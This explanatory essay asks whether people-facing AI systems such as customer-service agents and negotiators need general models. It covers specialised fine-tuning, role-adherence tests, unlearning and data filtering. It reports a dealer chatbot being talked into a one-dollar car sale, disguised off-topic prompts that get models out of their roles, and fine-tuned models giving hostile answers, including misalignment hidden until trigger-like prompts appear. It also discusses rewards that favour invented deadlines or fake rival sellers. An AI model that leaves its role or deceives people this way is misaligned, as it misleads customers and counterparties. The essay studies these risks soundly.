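Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, reports that its specialised model does better at customer service than frontier models. In *The age of vertical models is here*, the company announced that it had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0, the general model that wrote most of Fin's answers, with its own model, Apex. By the company's figures, quoted in Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*, Apex resolves 73.1% of customers' issues, compared with 71.1% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that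 customer service doesn't require all the breadth of a frontier model. Intercom argues that general models are more intelligent than the work needs.

But Apex was itself built from a general model. Intercom told VentureBeat that it had started with an open-weights model, one that anyone can download, but declined to name it. It then trained that model further on years of customer-service data.

T-Tech did the same with Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, and Stoianov and colleagues explain how. They first split past replies by staff into separate factual claims and checked each claim against the documents and customer records that the model could see. About a quarter of the claims failed this check, so a model that simply imitated staff would have learned to make statements it had no basis for. They then rewarded the model mainly according to

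*p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*),

where *p* is the share of the model's own claims that its evidence supports, and *c* measures how much of the staff's verified content it covers. A complete answer in which every claim has support earns 1. If half the claims lack support, it earns 0.5. An answer with full support that covers none of the staff's points earns 0.3, so saying something true but useless is worth little.

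Before this training, reviewing software flagged 69% of the written answers from T-Tech's model for an unsupported claim, a distortion or a broken rule. Afterwards, the software flagged 8.6%, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model without this training. In a nine-day trial with customers, the two models did about equally well, with T-Tech's closing 84.4% of conversations without staff and GPT-5.5 closing 85.2%.

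The training used only 4,270 conversations, which is far too few to teach a model to read and write, so nearly all of its command of language must have come from Qwen's general training. Stoianov and colleagues also left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of extra ones. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model can still write code or explain chemistry, but it probably can, unless someone applies a method for removing such abilities.

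### Leaving the role

In December 2023, visitors to a Californian car dealer's website found that its assistant, which ran on ChatGPT, had abilities its job didn't require. It wrote computer code on request, and one visitor got it to agree to sell a new Chevrolet for a dollar. The dealer had given a general model a narrow job, with only written instructions to keep it to that job.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well such instructions work. They gave each model 21 roles in turn, including bank helper and medical scheduler, with a list of what each role allowed. They then asked questions within the role, academic questions clearly outside it, and the same academic questions reworded to seem within it.

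| Model | Answered questions within its role | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The best models of 2025 kept to their roles very well in this test, though Lei and colleagues still got a flagship model to answer a coding question with further rewording. One lapse could also lead to others. After Llama 3.3 answered one disguised question while acting as a personnel assistant, it refused only 53% of plain off-topic questions, down from 99.6%.

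Adding a reminder of the role after each question raised Llama's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85%. The same reminder cut the share of questions that a smaller Gemini model answered, among those it was supposed to answer, from 97% to 57%. Instructions can therefore narrow what a system does, but developers have to check the effect on each model.

An assistant can also cause trouble while staying within its role. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him false information about claiming a reduced fare for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was there to answer questions about fares, so a narrower system could have made the same mistake.

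The harm that leftover abilities can do depends heavily on which actions a company permits. T-Tech's model might write a visitor a program, but its tools only read records, so it can't run the program or pay anybody a bonus. In the terms used at the start for robotaxis and chatbots, it has broad skills and little autonomy. An agent that can issue refunds or close accounts has more autonomy, and a customer who talks it out of its instructions could do more harm with it.

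### What the work requires and what is cheap

The T-Tech experiment is good evidence that language models outperform scripts when requests are mixed or unusual. It doesn't show that the model has to be general, because it didn't test a language model trained from scratch only on customer service. Such a model might handle the stolen wallet case well even if it were useless for chemistry questions.

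A model trained only on service chats might not work as well. Customers mention funerals, visas and broken boilers, often in several languages, and a model needs training data that covers these topics. A collection of service chats large enough to include them all would be fairly broad. But it would probably contain little about how to write malware, so the resulting model could still be much narrower than Qwen.

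Few companies have enough customer-service conversations to train a language model from scratch on them. Intercom might, since it says Fin's records contain billions of customer-service data points, but it could download a general model instead. Intercom's McCabe told VentureBeat that initial training is "kind of a commodity now" and that the hard part is what comes afterwards.

Cost influences how large a model companies choose. T-Tech wanted its own model to control running costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier. According to the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom was spending $250,000 a month to summarise conversations with a GPT model, and saved almost all of it by switching to a specially trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Both companies moved to smaller models once they could, but still started from general ones. Training a narrow model from scratch would have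 cost them more, and customers might not have noticed any difference.

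## Does learning about people make a model better at everything else?

T-Tech and Intercom started from general language models because general training had already taught those models to read and write. The same training seems to teach models a good deal about what people think and want. But this doesn't show that dealing with people pushes a system toward general capability. That would be true only if training a system to understand people also made it better at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or programming.

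### What general training teaches about people

In a 2024 study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks like the one about Sally's marble. In a typical story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what they think is inside. Each task also included three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right. Older models solved none. Two OpenAI models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75% in June 2023, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski suggested that the ability might be a by-product of better language skills. The newer models differed from the older ones in training as well as size, so the scores don't show how much size alone contributed.

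James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests, also in 2024. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising when someone had said something tactless by mistake, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion about what the speaker knew. Llama 2 did better than people on that test, but follow-up tests suggested that this was only because it was biased towards assuming that the speaker didn't know.

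Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, had shown in 2023 that such results could easily mislead. When he made the popcorn bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at it would believe the label, even though they could see the popcorn. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score, because a model that had only learned the usual pattern of these stories would pass the standard versions and fail the altered ones. Kosinski's true-belief stories offer some protection, since a model that always expects a mistaken belief will fail them, but no set of controls can rule out every shortcut a model might have learned.

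Researchers also disagree about what passing a test would show, even if the system used no shortcut. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, point out that a language model can predict where someone will go without containing a separate representation of that person's beliefs that researchers could edit to see whether the prediction changes. Under a stricter standard, a system would need something like that representation to count as having a model of minds. A company choosing a customer-service system can mostly ignore this dispute, but it needs to know whether the system will still predict people's behavior accurately in situations unlike those in the tests.

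More recent models still have uneven abilities. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions covering 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. It found large differences in performance and persistent weaknesses in particular areas, though newer models may have overcome some of these. Answering a question about someone's belief may also be easier for a model than using the answer, a gap that *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines. For example, an airline's assistant might correctly answer that a traveller doesn't know their flight has been cancelled, but fail to mention the cancellation when the traveller asks about luggage.

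### From a trading game to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that social training might improve unrelated abilities. They trained language models by self-play on three games: tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation in which two players trade wood and gold that they value differently. The models were rewarded only for winning, and the training included no mathematics problems.

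The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its score on one set of American competition problems rose from 42% to 62%.

Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%, less than self-play did. Playing against a fixed opponent also helped less than self-play, because the model learned to exploit that opponent and then stopped improving. Playing against random moves made the model worse. So the gain from self-play seems to have depended on an opponent that kept getting better.

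But an improving opponent doesn't have to be a social one. Poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, and adding tic-tac-toe and negotiation raised it by only about one more point. Poker has some social content, since players guess what an opponent holds and whether they are bluffing. However, the habits of reasoning that Liu and colleagues found had carried over from the games to mathematics were working through cases one by one, calculating expected values and spotting patterns, none of which is specific to people.

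Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *STRATAGEM*. They used the same three games and starting model, but also rewarded reasoning that GPT-4 judged to be abstract and to develop over the course of a game. They then trained separate models on each game. The averages below cover the eight sets of questions that Liu and colleagues used.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
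| None | 33.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 40.7% |
| Poker only | 42.0% |
| Negotiation only | 40.4% |
| All three games | 43.3% |

Training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no negotiation or hidden information, improved the model as much as training on a negotiation game did. This is hard to explain if the improvement came from learning to understand another player. The negotiation game also wasn't clearly better preparation for other social games. When Liu and colleagues tested their models against Gemini 2.0 Flash in an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception, the model trained on negotiation won 83% of games and the one trained on tic-tac-toe won 80%, compared with 50% for the original model.

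The size of the effect is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL with its official code, and their figures imply an average gain of 4.4 percentage points on the same eight question sets, less than half the original 10.5. Half of that smaller gain came from a single set, and the score on the competition problems fell from 50% to 45%. Some sets are so small that one or two questions can change the score by several points, so either group's result on a single set is weak evidence.

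### Did the games teach reasoning or bring it out?

Qwen3-4B-Base had already learned a lot of mathematics from its general training, but nobody had trained it to answer questions well. Playing games that required step-by-step reasoning before each move may have taught it to use what it already knew. The results for other models fit this explanation. SPIRAL raised the average by only 2.0 points for a Llama model already trained to follow instructions, and by 1.4 points for a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model. If the games had taught something new, these models should have gained more, unless they had already learned it elsewhere.

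Systems trained from scratch don't have this hidden ability, and DORA, the *Overcooked* cooks and Gigaflow's driving network all learned to deal with others without becoming general. Their narrowness is partly by design, because a network that can only output Diplomacy moves couldn't show mathematical skill even if it had some. A fairer test would be to adapt such a network's inputs and outputs to an unrelated task, train it on that task, and see whether it learned faster than an untrained network.

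Doering and colleagues come closest to training theory of mind alone. They simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Each pedestrian had lasting preferences, and some wrongly believed that certain places were closed. The researchers trained a network on 2,040 of these walks, telling it what each pedestrian wanted and believed. They then tested it on new pedestrians, giving it only their earlier walks and the start of the current one. Halfway through a walk, it predicted the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 4% for a random guess. When the researchers changed its estimate of what a pedestrian wanted from a class to a meal, for example, the predicted destination shifted towards places to eat.

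This network can infer something like a desire, although it has no language and no information about food. It was much worse at identifying false beliefs, and removing the part that represented beliefs hardly changed how well it predicted destinations. The network shows that a system can have some theory of mind without broad knowledge, but only in a setting where the researchers listed the possible desires and beliefs in advance.

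### Training on ten million human choices

Another way to test the effect of social training is to train a general model on a large amount of data on human behavior. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, with a model called Centaur. They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices. Most of the experiments were about learning, memory and decisions, such as choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They then took Llama 3.1, a general 70-billion-parameter model, and trained a small set of extra parameters to predict each participant's next choice.

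Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. Its average score is equivalent to assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a choice between two, or gave it logic problems, which its training had not covered.

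If learning about people improved a model generally, Centaur should have become better at other things. Binz and colleagues tested it on standard AI benchmarks and found that performance stayed stable, with improvements on some. They presented this as evidence that the training had done no harm. Oh and Gobet repeated the training with 14 smaller models in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) and report that it measurably weakened abilities far from the training material. Neither result looks like a push toward general capability, although training more of the models' parameters might have had a larger effect in either direction.

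Critics doubt that Centaur learned much about people. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that much of its advantage comes from patterns in each person's sequence of choices. Someone who has pressed the same button five times may well press it again, whatever the experiment is about. They found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even without a description of the task.

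Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed instructions would have answered "J" and predicted people's choices badly. Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four experiments. When they removed everything except the past choices, Centaur beat the specialised models in two. But it did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it must have been using some of the information they removed.

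Oh and Gobet tested this more widely, on 27 experiments, but with their own smaller models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained when they removed information.

| What the model could read | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices, with details of options and results replaced by vague words | −12% |
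| Past choices only | −26% |

A negative figure means that the model did worse than random guessing. On average, then, past choices alone were not enough for accurate predictions, and the models depended heavily on what participants had seen and what had happened to them. But a model trained on full descriptions may predict poorly simply because vague wording such as "some points" is unfamiliar. A model trained on the vague descriptions from the start might have made better use of past choices, so the table probably understates how much they reveal.

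Other critics argue that even accurate predictions wouldn't make Centaur a model of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that we should expect a system good at extracting statistical regularities to succeed on data full of them. According to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. These are serious problems for a theory of psychology, but they matter less for a machine that has to work with people. For example, a self-driving car can predict that a pedestrian will hesitate without hesitating in the same way itself.

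### When a larger model predicts people better

Oh and Gobet's comparison of model sizes is more relevant to narrow systems. Size hardly mattered on experiments that the models had trained on. With enough extra trainable parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted new participants as well as the researchers' own copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur.

Larger models did clearly better on 18 unfamiliar experiments. A general model with 14 billion parameters and no special training on human choices outperformed 11 of the 14 models that had such training, although all 14 had beaten it on the familiar experiments. The skill that smaller models gained from training on people's choices often didn't carry over to new situations, but something the larger models had learned from general text did.

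This supports the premise that predicting people in open settings requires breadth. It also suggests that a small model might be enough when a company knows which situations its system will face and can train on those. The evidence is indirect, though, because larger models differ from smaller ones in reasoning ability as well as in knowledge. Choosing between slot machines on a screen is also very different from deciding to cross a road.

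### Can predicting people take more ability than being one?

General training and social training are hard to separate in language models, because people wrote most of the text the models learn to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can require more ability than its writers had. If so, training a system to predict people could keep improving it after it reached human level.

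One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Its author can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that processes the page from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes had 500 digits each, the author's computer could still multiply them instantly, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky thinks people's behaviour can also be harder to predict than to produce. A person can make up a nonsense word and just say it, but a model would need an extraordinary amount of information about the speaker to give that exact word a 20% chance beforehand.

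The example shows that writing something can be much easier than predicting it, but not that a model trained to predict text will learn to do the prediction. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models won't factor large numbers. Several readers defended a more modest reading, in which the point is only that training continues to reward improvements beyond human ability.

The prime list is also a poor example of learning about people. Even complete knowledge of the author's character would not be enough for a model to find the factors, because the difficult part is the arithmetic. Predicting text pushes a model toward general capability largely because people write about everything, including mathematics, medicine and the law. Recordings of how people move through a junction cover much less. Waymo's driving models also improved as they grew, but they were trained to predict movement, and learning medicine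 would not have improved those predictions.

A system that works with people rarely needs perfect prediction. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that it compared different standards, since people also spend their lives predicting things but only have to do it well enough to function. A self-driving car also only has to predict well enough. Suppose it slows for ten people at the kerb and only one steps out. Perfect prediction would avoid nine unnecessary delays, saving 27 seconds if each lasts three seconds. Passengers would value that time, but the saving is small enough to limit how much a company would pay for a better model of pedestrians.

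Bargaining rewards accuracy more. If a seller would accept anything above £60 for a table, a buyer's AI that knows the exact limit can offer £61, while one that knows only that the limit is between £50 and £80 has to offer £80 to be sure of a deal. Almost any fact about the seller could help narrow that range, such as that they are moving house on Saturday. If the seller also uses an AI, each side gains by predicting the other more accurately than it is predicted itself, and there is no obvious level of ability at which either side would want to stop improving its AI.

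## Can a broadly trained model be cut back to its task?

A company that wants only a service agent or a negotiator may have to start with a general model, but it could then try to remove what the job doesn't need. It could copy the wanted behaviour into a smaller model (distillation), delete parts of the network (pruning), or train the model to lose specific knowledge (unlearning). If it trains the model itself, it could also leave certain subjects out of the training data.

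### Learning the parts first

Training on a broader set of tasks can be necessary even for a narrow skill, at least in an artificial case. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to determine whether the number of ones at 16 particular positions in a 64-bit string was odd or even. None of 40 networks trained on this task alone learned it within two billion examples. When training also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 learned it. A network that can do the four easier tasks only has to combine their answers to do the full task.

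If bargaining depends on reading, arithmetic and guessing motives in the same way, a model trained only on bargaining transcripts might learn very slowly. But Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text.

### Copying the task into a smaller model

In distillation, which Waymo already uses for its cars, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model. If the student starts from random parameters, it can learn only what those outputs reveal. The teacher can also write millions of practice conversations, which would help companies that have too few service chats to train a narrow model from scratch.

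*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, argues that most of an agent's requests to its language model are simple enough for small models, and outlines how to move them. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends keeping large models as a fallback for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements that take nuanced understanding. An upset customer with a strange problem could easily be one of those cases, so a company that followed this advice would still have a broad model in its system. Small models aren't necessarily narrow either. The small Qwen models in the customer-service tests had general training.

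### Deleting parts of the network

To prune the large model, the developer estimates how much worse it would do at the wanted task without each component, such as a neuron, then deletes the components that matter least. A little more training on the task restores the lost performance.

Cutting a network back to one skill would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated skills and tried to keep only one. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the other. But when they trained the network on the wanted skill before deleting neurons, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

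Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, to predict Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than distilling a new model from a teacher with eight billion parameters. But after some retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that mattered least for Python. The model's ability to predict Python doesn't seem to be stored separately from its other abilities. They didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so pruning may not have made the models much narrower, even though it made them smaller.

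### Training a model to forget

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge and tries to keep everything else. The developer collects a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set on other subjects, then trains the model to do badly on the first and well on the second. One common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on forget texts and keeps it stable on retain texts.

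Models often retain knowledge they were trained to unlearn. In one test, researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and check whether it recovers the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods. The retraining didn't include the recovered facts, so the model must have retained them. Even harmless training on an unrelated task can undo unlearning.

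Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's behaviour can be a misleading guide to what training has removed. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their outputs almost matched. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A network that started from random parameters and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

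It therefore helps to unlearn first and then distil into a fresh network, but this is expensive. Lee and colleagues found a cheaper version, in which they damage the unlearned model and train it to copy its undamaged self. The damaged model's parameters are

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where θ stands for the unlearned model's parameters and *N* for random noise. A larger α erases more of the old model, and β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, this matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power. When they applied a milder version to Gemma-2-2B, an existing general model, its average score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88%. They suspect that they retrained it too little.

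Newer methods may reduce the need for distillation. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), one unlearned model stayed close to a model that had never seen the removed data, even during retraining, though the retraining used only a tenth of that data.

How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. A bank's customers can only send messages to its agent, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weights model can retrain it. The bank's engineers might accidentally restore removed knowledge when they retrain the agent on new chats.

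### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A model that isn't trained on text about a subject has no knowledge of it to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", which came to 8–9% of the documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones.

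On one of two tests of the hazardous knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading and unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, over ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use hazardous information when a question came with a passage that contained it, and a service agent with a search tool might find such a passage.

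Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that mostly harmless documents could stay in the training data. They removed medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects that their models were too small to master. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, and no worse in other subjects.

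Filtering also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of other requests. This could help keep assistants from answering questions outside their role.

Filters make mistakes, however. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the harm from such mistakes. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology change only a set-aside part of the network, which they later deleted. Reaching the same general performance took about 6% more computing power. They then measured how much biology text it took to restore the missing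 knowledge.

| How they removed biology | Tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Deleting the set-aside part | 92 million |

Filtering may have drawbacks that these experiments did not detect. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power, not filtering the data worked best. However, they studied filtering for quality, not for hazardous subjects.

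A service agent could probably do its job almost as well without virology, although none of these studies tested the models on customers. Removing all of medicine could do more harm, because an airline's agent needs to understand why a passenger who has just had their appendix out wants to change a flight. Removing either subject also leaves a model that can still write code, draft contracts and explain chemistry. To make the model narrow this way, a developer would have to list every subject to remove and check that customers never bring up any of them.

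### When narrow training has broad effects

Developers usually adapt a general model to a task by training it further on that task, but this can also change its behaviour elsewhere. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, where they trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the model then produced insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this broader change emergent misalignment.

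The effect isn't limited to code or to one model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on wrong advice about health, personal finance or car maintenance also caused it, and subtly wrong advice was slightly worse than obviously wrong advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in four model families. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was for teaching. The writer's intentions, as implied by the code, seem to have mattered more than the flaws themselves.

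The cause is still in dispute, but one explanation is that the model learns to act like the kind of person who would give such answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises evidence for this, including a finding that models learn a broad change of character more easily than one limited to the task. It also describes an objection that training only on narrow data is unrealistic, and that developers should mix in ordinary data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured size of the effect can change substantially depending on which model grades the answers.

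Further training can hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour brought its rate of bad answers to the standard questions close to zero. When the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding task, bad answers returned on two of the eight questions.

These experiments show changes in behaviour, not new abilities. They don't mean that training a model on ordinary refund requests will make it hostile. But if a company trained an agent on chats in which staff misled customers to stop them cancelling, the agent could also behave badly in situations that have little to do with cancellations. Tests limited to the agent's job might miss this.

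### Could a service agent do without persuasion?

Persuasion is much harder to separate from a service agent's work than virology is. The agent may have to calm someone down, explain why it can't give a refund and get them to accept a replacement. Knowledge of how to persuade people is also spread much more widely through the training data. A list of technical terms can pick out many papers on viruses, but people persuade one another in novels, adverts, product reviews and letters of apology.

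O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) similarly argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language are different problems. Persuasion involves both precise knowledge, such as a named sales technique, and a general feel for what will move a listener. Rathi and Radford warn that their filter identifies text about a subject, which may not be the text that teaches a skill.

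In the closest experiment on social ability, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026, *On Emergent Social World Models*) switched off at most 1% of the units in each of 20 existing language models. They chose units that responded differently to stories about people's beliefs, wishes or intentions than to similar stories that didn't require thinking about minds. The models got worse at theory-of-mind questions and at understanding what people mean beyond their literal words, but not clearly worse at two general language tests.

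This suggests that an agent with less ability to reason about minds would also be worse at understanding hints and indirect requests. The evidence is weak, though, because switching off the chosen units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the study's statistical scale, only 0.06 more than switching off an equal number of unresponsive units. Switching off the chosen units also affected the models' ability to keep track of objects as they moved, so some of the shared mechanisms may not be social at all.

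Removing a broad skill can also damage a model generally. *SCALPEL* (2026) tried to remove 24 abilities, one at a time, from a small Llama model. Most removals did little harm to other abilities, but removing "language generation" cut the model's score on that task by 22% and its overall score by about 17%. The dialogue results also suggested the method had removed too much.

Some social traits can be changed separately from others. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's tendency to attribute a mind to itself is separable from its ability to reason about other minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), removing a model's safety training more than doubled its rating of its own mind, but changed its scores on two theory-of-mind tests by only −1.4 and +0.2 percentage points,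 neither significant. A developer may therefore be able to change what a model tends to say about minds without making it worse at understanding people. Other work, such as *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), aims to remove bad social behaviour, but a model can stop deceiving people and still know how to persuade them.

No published experiment appears to have removed knowledge of persuasion from a model and measured how well it then served customers or bargained. A good test would train several otherwise identical models from scratch:

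- one on all the data
- one without virology
- one without explicit instruction in persuasion, such as sales manuals and guides to fraud
- one that also lacked examples of persuasion, such as adverts and arguments
- one without a random selection of text, as large as the largest of the other cuts.

The models would have to be large enough to hold a convincing conversation, which would make the experiment expensive. Researchers would then train them all on the same service chats and test them with people before and after. They could measure persuasion as in the Diplomacy study, by counting how often the model changed people's plans. To measure service, they could have customers make ordinary complaints and unexpected requests, and try to talk the agent into a forbidden refund. An agent that doesn't know how persuasion works might be easier to manipulate.

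If a model became much less persuasive but served customers as well as before, developers could remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. If both scores fell together, and by more than in the model with random cuts, customer service would depend on much of the same knowledge as persuasion. The service chats might also teach the model to persuade again, because they show staff persuading customers. Leaving persuasion out of the general training data would then achieve little unless the company also gave up part of the training for the job.

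## Does a system that must model people become less safe?

Even if a company can't remove a service agent's knowledge of persuasion, it can limit what the agent does. A broad model loses the safety of a narrow one only if such limits are inadequate. How well they work depends a good deal on the job and on how easily someone could loosen them later.

### Broad knowledge for a bounded task

The technologist Eric Drexler argues that limiting a system's task does not require limiting its knowledge. The main example in his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is machine translation, which people once called AI-complete because it can require knowledge of almost any subject. Google's system at the time represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages, but it only translated text. Nobody had to define translation formally to limit the system to that task, because it was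 trained and scored only on translation.

Drexler expected broad knowledge to be harmless in many other tasks, including driving, but left open how many. Such knowledge might even make some systems safer, since a system that can predict what people would disapprove of can avoid doing it.

The translation programs Drexler described could only translate. Today's general language models can translate too, but the car dealer's assistant showed that instructing a model to stick to one task restricts it less reliably than never teaching it anything else. After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler acknowledged having expected specialised systems rather than one technology that could do so many jobs. Drexler still thought that further training and instructions kept such models to their tasks, though imperfectly.

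Drexler also qualified the argument, warning that the same understanding of the world could create enormous risks if autonomous companies used it to maximise profit without constraint.

### Translation and negotiation

Translation is safe because of how developers score it, not because it turns text into text, which a negotiating program also does. Developers can score a translation by comparing it with a good one, regardless of what readers do next. They usually score a negotiating program by the deal it gets, which depends on changing what the other person does.

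Drexler draws a related distinction between scoring advice by its results and scoring it by how well it works if accepted. Suppose an energy supplier's assistant recommends a tariff that would save a customer £100 a year. If it describes the tariff plainly, half of customers accept. If it invents a deadline, 80% do. Scoring by results gives the plain description an average of £50 and the invented deadline £80. Scoring by how well the advice works if accepted gives both £100, so the assistant gains nothing by inventing the deadline. Scoring by results can also favour worse advice. A tariff that saved only £70 but that 90% of customers accepted would score £63, more than the plain description of the better tariff.

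This solution works for the user of an AI negotiator but not for the other side. A buyer's AI could tell its user what would probably happen if they offered £70 for a table, and leave the choice to them. But once the AI writes to the seller, the seller's decision is part of the result. If the AI gets the price down to £61 by inventing a rival seller, a score based on price rewards the lie. Developers could penalise false statements, but they would find it harder to define unfair pressure that uses only true ones, such as reminding the seller that they have to move house on Saturday.

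Customer service can resemble either translation or negotiation, depending on the reward. T-Tech mostly rewarded its model for supported, relevant claims, which made the job more like translation. If the company had rewarded closing conversations without involving staff, the model would have been rewarded for making customers give up. A driverless car influences people too, for example by edging forward until another driver yields, but it has far fewer ways to do so.

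Competition may undermine even a good scoring method. Drexler warns that if developers succeed by attracting the most demand for their systems' advice, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

### The case for keeping people out of the model

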